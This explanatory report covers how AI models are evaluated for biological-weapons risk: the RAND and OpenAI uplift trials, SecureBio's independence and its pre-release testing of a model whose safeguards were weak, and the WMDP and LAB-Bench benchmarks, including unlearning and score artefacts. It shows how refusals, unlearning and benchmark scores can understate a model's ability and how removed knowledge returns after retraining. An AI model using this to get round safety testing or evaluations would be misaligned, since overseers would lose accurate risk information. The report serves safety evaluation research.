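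Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but these are harder to trust because language models write long answers, while people often leave out details they have found. Innovation scores were low for everyone. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material participants could find without GPT-4, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.

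The two trials are less independent than they look. Gryphon supplied 18 of the researchers and two of the eight judges in RAND's trial. The firm also wrote the tasks and marking rules for OpenAI's trial and marked the answers, and Casagrande co-authored the OpenAI study. If Gryphon was wrong about which knowledge matters, the mistake probably affected both trials.

### The dispute over the correction

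OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, but this result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one in twenty tests of a model with no effect gives a false positive. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. That makes 50 comparisons, so a model with no effect would produce two or three false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001.

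No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated outcomes without a clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. Marcus thought the company had made an honest mistake that understated the danger.

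He was right about the main question. A score on one half-hour task is noisier than an average over five, so testing each task separately reduces statistical power, and the correction reduces it further. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes tend to rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness surely do. It suited OpenAI's purpose badly too, because the company wanted a "tripwire" to give early warning of danger and acknowledged that missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm.

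Some of his other arguments are weaker. Marcus noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coins all landing heads, which happens by chance one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better researchers, its results would have been higher on every task. He also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against 1 of 25 without it. A split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and he had picked out a striking example.

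Dropping the correction altogether is justified only if total accuracy was the main question from the start, because with five measures and two cohorts, someone could have singled out any of ten totals afterwards. Marcus proposed the right remedy, which was to test more experts and register a single test in advance.

### Why "mild uplift" settles nothing

The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the 95% interval around that gain can be no wider than about −0.2 to +1.9. It can include zero because a one-sided test is easier to pass than a two-sided one. GPT-4 may therefore have raised experts' scores by almost nothing or by nearly two points out of ten.

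OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". The phrase "at most" is too strong, since the data are compatible with twice the gain observed in the trial. OpenAI could have called the model safe only if the confidence interval had been entirely below the smallest gain that matters, and dangerous only if it had been entirely above that gain. Nobody knew what that gain was, and OpenAI's own framework had left the figures blank.

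To interpret the scores, OpenAI counted the people who reached 8 out of 10, which it treated as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had not said how many more people would be worrying. It admitted that turning such results into a risk threshold was difficult and called for research on how to do it.

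Many readers found this uncertainty reassuring. One forum user wrote in a post's title that OpenAI's report "also finds no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of bioterrorism, and later added a note about Marcus's objection. An AI newsletter ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more careful. He thought both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results, because they had tested planning and access to information, not the creation of a weapon. He advised reading the trials mainly as lessons for better experiments.

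The obvious next step was a larger trial, but OpenAI had kept this one small partly for safety. Each trial teaches another group of people about biological threats, and other developers would be running their own trials. Participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. Expert time was also expensive, at $100 an hour according to Walsh. If experts' average scores varied as much as the footnote allows, 25 people per group gave a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.3 points with a single test. With the stricter threshold for 50 comparisons, the same chance required a gain of about 2.1 points.

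### How an effect could have stayed hidden

Inexperienced users were an obstacle, as were small samples, because a trial of this kind tests a model together with its user. Many users in 2023 had little practice, and Casagrande said that many of RAND's researchers were unfamiliar with language models. They may have asked poor questions or not thought to use the model where it could have helped. This is an elicitation problem, and it means that an existing model's uplift can grow after testing as people learn to use it.

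OpenAI gave its participants training and time to practise. About half of its students already used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. Earlier experience with the models had no visible effect on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out. RAND's black cell might have shown what skilled users could achieve with a model, but judging by their logs, its members seem to have succeeded by reading the scientific literature carefully, without relying on the model.

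A small share of the participants whom OpenAI gave GPT-4 never consulted it. The company defended this as realistic, since a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool. But non-use lowers the measured gain, and the relevant figure for a capability evaluation is the gain among people who use the model. If a model adds one point for everyone who uses it and a fifth of the group does not, the trial will show an average gain of 0.8 points, and will need over 50% more participants to detect it as reliably as a one-point gain.

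Refusals had a similar effect. Mouton and colleagues found that LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. The LLM B team in one scenario said it was getting the information it needed, then received the lowest score of the twelve red cells, so users' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of their plans. In OpenAI's trial, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Only OpenAI's experts tested a model without this obstacle, and they made the largest gains. Refusals may have hidden some of the models' ability in the other groups, but the difference in expertise could also explain the experts' larger gains.

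Time limits could bias measured uplift in either direction. A five-hour session may understate it, because an attacker has months to learn from a model, notice mistakes and try again. A short session can also exaggerate uplift if the model mainly saves time, since people without it would catch up if they had longer. RAND gave its teams seven weeks, so the internet-only teams had a chance to catch up. But it scored the quality of the plans, so a team that used a model to reach the same quality in half the hours would have shown no uplift. OpenAI measured time and found no saving. It also tested GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, which may have made the model less useful than the public product.

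The marking rules could hide progress as well. In OpenAI's accuracy score, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. This reflects real projects, in which one early failure can stop everything. But, as Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. A model that helped only with later steps would add nothing to that person's score. The rule can also favour the model, because correcting one early mistake earns the participant credit for all the later steps they got right. These jumps make scores more variable, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

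RAND's scale had the opposite weakness. It summarised an entire attack plan in two scores, so plans with very different flaws could score the same. Mouton and colleagues suggested dividing the criteria more finely, and Walsh suggested comparing why plans failed. Either change would show what a model had helped with, even in a trial too small to give a reliable average.

### Results about the models of 2023

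These trials provide very little evidence about later models. RAND tested models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year. Mouton and colleagues stressed that they had not measured how far attack planning lay beyond the models' ability, so they could not say whether the next generation would manage it. They had also not tested models without safeguards. Anthropic later ran a small planning trial with a much newer model, and the novices with access to it got some uplift.

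RAND later published very different conclusions. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. They particularly criticised assessments that rely on the need for tacit knowledge to stop an attacker. The reports on both trials had offered similar reassurance by stressing how hard the laboratory work would be. Only trials with real laboratory work could test whether that difficulty would stop an attacker. Another RAND report, published in August 2026, set out nine ways to reduce the risk of someone using AI to design and release a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

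## SecureBio, an evaluation team started to meet AI companies' demand

The planning trials took a lot of expert time, and each assessed only one or two models. AI companies had promised to test every major new model, so they also needed tests they could run repeatedly, and biologists to write them. SecureBio became one of their main suppliers. Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT group ran the classroom exercise, had founded it as a non-profit to prevent pandemics.

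Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, calls its AI programme a "bootstrapped initiative" that responded to demand from AI companies. He wrote this in an afterword to *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, the farewell post of Seth Donoughe, who directed the programme until July 2026.

### A few months' money

When Mueller joined, around the start of 2022, SecureBio was little more than a plan called Delay, Detect, Defend, which did not involve language models. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would delay an attack, genetic monitoring would detect a new disease early, and a form of ultraviolet light would protect people from catching it.

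SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio* describe the AI programme near its beginning. SoGive, which advises donors, spoke to Mueller and a colleague on 30 January 2024. The AI work cost $700,000 every six months, which paid for people including a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant and outside contractors. SecureBio could afford this from its core funds only until March or April. It would then have to slow down, but thought it could speed up again later because the staff were contractors. It had one software engineer of its own, and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, led on computing infrastructure, at least for a related project on safeguards.

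SecureBio told SoGive that AI was not yet likely to be a source of new pandemic risk. Like the AI companies, it was building tests for an ability it did not think any model had.

Although the demand for the tests came from AI companies, SecureBio was asking donors to fund them. SoGive's notes mention no payments from the companies, but SoGive published only the parts of the conversation it thought most interesting. It is unclear whether the companies were willing to pay the full cost of the tests.

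SecureBio also made slightly different evaluations for each company. A company could get a test that suited its own models and policy, but nobody could compare results across companies. If one company's model scored 40% and a rival's scored 55% on a different test, the rival's model might be more capable or its test might be easier.

### From bespoke projects to licences

In February 2024, Mueller met Donoughe, a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago who studied how cells signal and form tissues. Jasper Götting, a virologist, arrived that spring to help lead the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research.

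The money for that test came through the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Forum's founding members, had set up the fund with several philanthropies in late 2023. It held just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a later grant to SecureBio for tests of AI agents.

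Paying through a shared fund made sense because no company had much reason to pay alone for a test that its rivals would also use. The Forum offered the finished questions to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. By mid-2025, the test was among the three most common benchmarks in companies' reports on biological risk, according to Ho and Berg.

Philanthropy paid for much of the rest. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024. The grant had to support the whole organisation, but spread evenly it came to about $670,000 every six months, slightly less than the AI work alone had cost at the beginning of that year. The AI team later secured its own multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which let it hire people and plan further ahead. The team tripled in size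 during 2025.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes that year as a move away from "bespoke projects". SecureBio's main commercial change was to begin licensing finished tests to several AI companies. Licensing lets a small non-profit earn money repeatedly from a test it developed once, and it means that different companies' models answer the same questions.

But licensing has a drawback for outsiders, because a company that runs a licensed test itself can choose the model version, prompts and tools, and decides how to report the score. SecureBio reserves at least one of its newer tests for independent assessments.

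Governments became customers too. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio, led by the research non-profit FAR.AI, to help it carry out the EU's AI Act. Over three years SecureBio will adapt its tests for the Commission, write new ones where there are gaps, and measure how human experts perform. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public contracts make SecureBio less dependent on the companies it tests, and a regulator has powers to act on a bad result that SecureBio lacks.

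In July 2026 Donoughe left for RAND to work on emergency preparedness, and Götting succeeded him. Two and a half years earlier, the team had been two or three months from running out of money. Mueller wrote that it now worked with all the leading AI companies and all the major government AI agencies.

### Why use an outside supplier

SecureBio told SoGive that if it did not do this work, companies might hire their own safety teams and do it inadequately, because an internal team creates more friction inside the company. It added that Gryphon and RAND did similar work but did not share its focus on "exponential" threats, which spread by themselves. SecureBio was looking for donations and so had an interest in making this case, but there are better arguments for outside testing. A company has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, and its employees cannot easily publish an alarming one.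 An outsider can also give the same test to competing companies, none of which would let a rival test it.

SecureBio's autumn 2026 assessment of an OpenAI model seems to strengthen the case for outside testing. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave SecureBio access to its next flagship model on 26 October, in several variants. One had no biological safeguards, and in another only the separate filters around the model were off. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later. With only the filters off, the model refused just 2.1% of the requests in one test of whether it would give dangerous help, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.

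OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Ordinary customers would have had some protection even without the update, since every variant with the full safeguards refused throughout. But the filters are not perfect, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals were a useful second barrier. OpenAI might have noticed the problem itself, but it had not fixed it in the version it sent out for testing, and the outside testers found it within days.

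### Companies pay, and companies open the door

SecureBio's customers are the companies whose models it evaluates. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, its essay calling for government action before a model becomes dangerous in biology, acknowledges the difficulties this creates: access varies between developers, companies often decide what the testing will cover, and nothing requires them to act on the findings. OpenAI fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra voluntarily.

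Companies also pay for some assessments. The OpenAI Foundation, whose endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI, has separately granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's other division, which monitors for outbreaks. While that grant was pending, the AI team published an assessment that criticised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that the team did not give in to the pressure on that occasion, though a gradual shift towards more lenient assessments would be harder to detect.

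SecureBio has published a set of principles in response to such worries. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and its public reports disclose whether anyone paid. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Companies see a report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also asks for versions of each model without safety training, and commits to saying publicly if its access was insufficient.

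Some of the rules protect the tests. Companies may not train models on the questions, and SecureBio keeps a separate set that it shares with nobody. If a model scored 70% on the shared questions and 50% on equally difficult private ones, SecureBio would suspect that the shared questions had leaked into the model's training data. SecureBio gives companies only overall scores on the tests it runs for them, so that they can't improve the result by working on particular questions.

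These rules prevent a company from paying for a good score or deleting a bad one, but they give an evaluator less protection against losing future work. A company that dislikes a report can hire someone else for its next model, or offer less time and a narrower scope, without breaking any of the rules. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies grant access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

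SecureBio also helped write the industry standard it follows, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. This is normal in a young field, where few other people know enough to write one, but it means the evaluators largely police themselves.

SecureBio has a further conflict of interest because it may end up testing models that it helped to make safe. Mueller and Donoughe report that the team supplied companies with training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out, and that these went into the design of several leading models. SecureBio promises to disclose conflicts of interest other than funding, which would let readers take this one into account but would not remove it.

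Refusing all company money would not obviously be better. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as evaluators in established industries are. If they had to rely on donations, few could keep the staff to test each new model, and SecureBio's own position in early 2024 shows how precarious that would be. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. Evaluators would then be less likely to lose business for writing an unfavorable report. The AI Safety Fund applied this idea to research on a small scale. Companies could still let a common fund shrink if they disliked what it paid for.

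Government funding does not always replace company funding either. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

### Access in 2026

Payment mattered more because evaluators had no right to examine models and, in 2026, still depended on invitations. In July some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. Several organisations often had to share one connection with a usage limit, which they reached before they could run large tests. The computing cost of the tests was also rising.

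SecureBio had better access to GPT-6.2 Astra. It had 18 days between first access and its final report, and it could test the model without biological safeguards, so refusals did not hide the model's biological knowledge. But the preliminary findings came after four days, and updated variants arrived with only a week left. A laboratory trial with people would not have fitted into the 18 days. Short access periods therefore favour automatic tests, regardless of how good the evidence from them is.

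SecureBio wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model that it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models for testing and deal with the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. The proposal addresses the right weakness, because companies could no longer choose whether to have those models tested. It would also create more work for SecureBio. The requirement would also need to specify who selects the evaluator, because if developers do, much of the evaluators' present dependence on them would remain.

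### How close this work is to a science

Eight days before the SoGive call, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) called evaluations "much more an art than a science". Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, divided the development of a field into three stages and illustrated them with aviation. A nascent field, like aviation in the early twentieth century, has few agreed practices. A maturing field has informal norms that companies, researchers and officials broadly share. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what should follow from a given result.

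Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, took their criteria from the testing of drugs, cars and aircraft. They wanted measurements that relate to real-world performance, improve through repeated use, and have lasting institutions behind them. They also wanted tests to be reliable, meaning they give consistent results, and valid, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure.

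In January 2024 SecureBio's work was still at an early stage. Its tests varied by customer, and its budget ran to the spring. Around that time, Esvelt and two MIT colleagues, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, submitted a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, asking for common standards that included rigorous evaluations before release.

Repeated improvement was the first criterion the work met, between 2025 and 2026. SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 and by late 2026 was also using a second version that is harder for models to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If the two versions are otherwise about equally difficult, shortcuts had contributed little to its score on the original. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate repeated improvement with the history of the thermometer, in which scientists learned from disagreements between instruments how to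 build better ones. They are much less impressed by benchmarks that developers produce quickly and expect to discard within months, and some of SecureBio's newer tests exist only because the old ones had become too easy for models.

Evaluations have also become more reliable. Apollo cited an estimate that trivial changes, such as an extra space before an answer, could move a model's score by about five percentage points, and research on some open models found swings of up to 76 points. SecureBio now runs the virology test at least ten times on each model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that it has also begun repeating a test of refusals after models are released, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' scores were steady from early October to early November 2026, but the share of harmless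 questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that a single test at launch would have missed.

Shared norms began to appear in August 2025, when *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. Two of its eight authors worked at SecureBio. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine governments and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. These documents and the contracts in Brussels and Washington fit Apollo's description of a maturing field.

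It has not gone much further. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessments, evaluators design their studies differently because technical standards are missing, which makes the results hard to compare. In August 2026, NTI, a security non-profit, put comparability first on the agenda of a new working group on biological evaluations (NTI, 2026). A score depends on the combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards, and two evaluators who use the same questions may differ on all of these.

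Validity is the hardest criterion, and nobody has met it. Mueller and Donoughe wrote in February 2026 that it "remains an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and Turner was still examining that gap in September in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). Engineers can check a crash test against thousands of real accidents, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects, but biological evaluators have no such record of AI-assisted attacks, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the tests. They can only compare their tests with something closer to the real task, such as uplift trials in a laboratory. Donoughe expects even those trials to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others, because scientists use models differently in the messier conditions of everyday laboratory work.

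Apollo also wanted a mature field to offer statistical guarantees, for instance that a bad outcome has less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening under normal use. No biological evaluation comes close to offering that. People also haven't settled what should happen after a given score. SecureBio expects dangerous ability to emerge along a spectrum, with no clear line, and writes that policymakers have yet to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. For now, the company that built the model usually decides whether it has crossed one.

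## WMDP and LAB-Bench, the first widely used question sets

Multiple-choice questions were much more practical than expert questioning or human trials for the repeated testing that companies had promised. A question set is expensive to write, but a computer can then give it to any model and mark the answers. Inspect Evals, a UK government library of ready-made tests, includes a version of *WMDP*, and anyone can run its thousands of questions by installing two software packages and typing a command.

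WMDP (March 2024) and LAB-Bench (July 2024) became two of the three benchmarks companies reported most often. Only WMDP was about weapons. FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that develops AI for science, built LAB-Bench to measure how well models could help with ordinary research, but companies used it for risk assessment.

### Asking about the neighbouring knowledge

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety led the work with Scale AI, a data company. Esvelt and several SecureBio staff were co-authors. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained that existing tests were private, relied on manual work and covered only a few specific routes to harm, so outside researchers could not use them to make models safer. But a public list of questions and answers about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers.

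WMDP's questions test knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They cover precursors (research that leads towards something hazardous), neighbours (less sensitive topics from the same field) and components (single parts of a larger whole). A high score doesn't prove that a model has the dangerous knowledge, but a very low score is strong evidence that it doesn't.

Academics and consultants first set out the stages of an attack, from the idea to the release, and then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team also took legal advice on export controls. The Center for AI Safety announced the set in *The WMDP Benchmark*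 with 4,157 questions. A revision within months cut this to 3,668, of which 1,273 were about biology. The whole set cost over $200,000, or about $55 a question.

This invented question has a similar style but a harmless subject:

> Why do microbiologists usually grow bacteria on agar rather than gelatin?
>
> A. Agar is cheaper.
> B. Agar contains more protein.
> C. Agar stays solid at body temperature, and few bacteria can digest it.
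> D. Agar kills mould.

The answer is C. Someone could know it without ever having grown anything, and Ho and Berg thought many of the real questions likewise resembled a science quiz.

Li and colleagues checked their proxy by giving two models the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This is useful evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, although with only 122 questions, chance could move a score by about eight percentage points either way. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project, so the comparison can't show whether scores on either set track practical ability.

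### Removing knowledge from a model

WMDP was also meant to test "unlearning", the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model. If a user finds a way around a model's refusal, the model may still give the answer unless the knowledge has been removed.

The launch version of the team's method, called CUT, pushed a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards the activity it produced when told that it was a novice. The method was designed to leave activity on ordinary text unchanged. Li and colleagues applied it to two freely available models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, and measured the effect with WMDP and MMLU, a general-knowledge test that also has four options per question.

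| Percent correct | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |

Both models lost nearly all their advantage over guessing on WMDP and kept most of their general knowledge. They also lost knowledge of introductory virology, which a medical student might want. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved researchers the unaltered model, which is reasonable for a model that a company runs on its own computers but would not help with one that people can download. When the team trained an altered model further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

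### LAB-Bench and the planted error

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, covers tasks that take up much of a working biologist's day. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe the original tasks and the harder set they replaced them with.

| Part of LAB-Bench | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find and use a result in a particular research paper |
| FigQA and TableQA | Interpret a scientific figure or table |
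| SuppQA | Find information in a paper's supplementary files |
| DbQA | Look up entries in biological databases |
| SeqQA | Work with DNA and protein sequences |
| CloningScenarios | Reason about a multi-step project to copy and join pieces of DNA |
| ProtocolQA | Work out why a laboratory procedure failed |

The 2024 version made these tasks easier than they are in practice. It used only multiple-choice questions, supplied figures already cut out of their papers, and put DNA sequences in the question text because models at the time could not handle files well.

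ProtocolQA was the part that companies concerned about misuse found most useful, since troubleshooting is where a novice without a supervisor would be expected to struggle. A question writer takes a written protocol and plants an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The model reads the altered protocol and a description of the failure, and has to find the cause. A kitchen version might look like this:

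> A recipe for yogurt says to heat milk to 85°C, immediately stir in a spoonful of live yogurt, and keep the mixture warm for eight hours. After eight hours it is still liquid. Which change is most likely to help?
>
> A. Use a larger bowl.
> B. Let the milk cool to about 43°C before adding the yogurt.
> C. Stir every hour.
> D. Add the yogurt before heating the milk.

The answer is B, because the hot milk killed the bacteria. This question needs a little more reasoning than the one about agar because the reader has to connect a symptom to a step. But anyone with an ordinary yogurt recipe could find the mistake by comparing the two texts.

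Ho and Berg objected to ProtocolQA because an attacker could usually get the correct published protocol, and because it is unclear whether planted errors resemble the ones people make. The objection is fair, but the test still has some value. People often fail even with correct protocols, through slips or because the text leaves something out, and then they have to reason from a symptom to a cause. A more serious problem is that a model may have read the original protocol in training and may simply notice that a number has changed. Laurent and colleagues used some unpublished protocols in the new version.

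OpenAI made its own, harder version of ProtocolQA by removing the answer options. This stops models from working backwards from the choices, but someone has to decide which answers to accept. Models tend to respond with a list of possible fixes, which gives them several guesses. The instructions in LABBench2 therefore specify a single error.

### How to read a score

With four options, guessing gives 25% on average. On 1,273 questions, a model that guessed every time would nearly always score between about 22.5% and 27.5%. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, the share it knows is

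(score − 25%) ÷ 75%

For Zephyr's 65.5%, that comes to 54%. This is an overestimate, because test-takers who don't know an answer rarely guess at random. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, as it is in the agar question above. "All of the above" is also usually right when it appears. If 42% is the real floor for guessing, the estimate for Zephyr falls to about 41%.

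The same paper tested how well a small Google model could answer questions without reading them. With the full questions, the model answered 172 correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For 39 of those, it also chose correctly in every order when it saw only the options, so consistent answers alone don't show solid knowledge.

Some of that may be legitimate. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes spotting the odd one out from using knowledge of the options to work out what the question was. A model that can infer the question may know the subject well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the guessable questions from WMDP's biology section, leaving 868. Their subset is a better test of knowledge, though they may have removed some good questions too.

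The number of questions also matters. The part of LABBench2 on designing a complete cloning experiment has only 14 tasks, so one more success raises the score by about seven percentage points.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro charted the model's results against those of earlier Gemini models but gave no human baseline, so readers could see that Gemini was improving but not how it compared with experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published expert scores for the six tests, which covered WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and a virology test. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

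These human baselines are less reliable than they look as a single line on a chart. On the virology test, the experts answered a harder version than the model did. Laurent and colleagues also repeat a warning about the human scores on CloningScenarios, which models have since surpassed. Many of those questions are easier with specialised software, so an expert's score depends partly on the tools available.

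Reed and colleagues call expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk, meaning that a model scoring below it is probably not dangerous. That is doubtful when the concern is that a model could help novices. Suppose novices with a search engine score 30% on a test, a model scores 50% and experts score 70%. The model scores well below the experts but might still help the novices, because it knows more than they do. A novice baseline would be more relevant to that risk, and an expert baseline to the risk that a model helps specialists do something new.

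### When a low score misleads

When Li and colleagues released WMDP, they anticipated Ho and Berg's rule that low scores are reassuring and high scores are ambiguous. They doubted high scores because a model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

A high WMDP score did not clearly show that a model was dangerous. GPT-4, for example, scored 81.6% on the first release of WMDP's biology questions, but OpenAI's trial, published weeks earlier, had found gains from GPT-4 that were too small or too uncertain to call a danger. A warning threshold of 80% would have flagged a model that had already been on sale for a year.

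The reassuring half of the rule is also mostly right, but it depends on how the tester ran the model. Refusals are the obvious problem, and Li and colleagues avoided it by checking which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. Missing tools are harder to deal with. DbQA was one of the hardest parts of LAB-Bench in 2024, partly because models then had little access to search. Laurent and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro, a recent model, did badly on questions that came with files because OpenAI's interface did not accept the right file types. Its low score on those questions is therefore not a measure of its ability in biology.

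O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models did poorly on WMDP and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A closed-book test would therefore make these models look safe, even though they might give a good deal of help to a user with a search engine.

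Unlearning causes a similar problem. After CUT, Zephyr scored 29.3%, well below the 42% that someone who knows no biology could get by always picking the longest answer. The method probably disrupted the model's processing whenever the subject came up, rather than just removing knowledge and leaving it able to guess sensibly. In a separate check, Yi-34B produced gibberish when the team tried to force an answer from it. Li and colleagues found that simple probes of the altered models' internal activity recovered almost nothing, which suggests that the change was more than superficial. But the cybersecurity scores recovered after further training, so a low score guarantees little once other people have the model.

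WMDP's two purposes, measuring dangerous knowledge and guiding its removal, conflict. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks this knowledge if nobody has tried to remove it. Once developers use the test to guide removal, they may lower the score by more than they lower the danger. Li and colleagues' unlearning text included the papers they had used to write the biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter keywords from the same collection. Scores on the 122 withheld questions fell along with scores on the public ones, which offers some reassurance.

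A low score is also evidence only about what the test measures. Li and colleagues criticised private evaluations for testing only a few narrow routes to harm, since a model could fail on those and still be dangerous elsewhere. WMDP is broader, but it would still miss a model that knew few facts and was very good at planning or explaining a difficult paper.

### Saturation within about a year

GPT-4 already scored above 80% on WMDP's biology section when WMDP appeared, so the section never had much room to measure stronger models. LAB-Bench remained useful slightly longer. By June 2025, 15 months after WMDP appeared and 11 months after LAB-Bench, Ho and Berg judged both largely saturated. On most of the public biology benchmarks they examined, models had gone from scoring below the experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them.

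Models have improved at different rates on different parts of LAB-Bench. DbQA remains difficult in 2026, while models have passed the human score on CloningScenarios. Laurent and colleagues made their new set of roughly 1,900 tasks more realistic by removing the answer options and often requiring the model to find the right paper or file itself. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on matching parts of the original. The size of that drop suggests that much of their earlier success depended on the convenient format. The models could still have been useful to a researcher, who could often supply the right paper or file.

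Companies kept using the old tests anyway. Reed and colleagues found ProtocolQA in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's main model reports from spring 2025, and WMDP in Google's. In 2026, xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 still had sections on WMDP, multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions and open-ended ProtocolQA, alongside newer tests such as SecureBio's harder Virology Capabilities Test. An old test allows comparison with earlier models and costs almost nothing to run. Li and colleagues had hoped that a high WMDP score could trigger a fuller investigation by human experts. That made sense when some leading models would have scored below the threshold, but if they all score above it, a company may as well start with the investigation.

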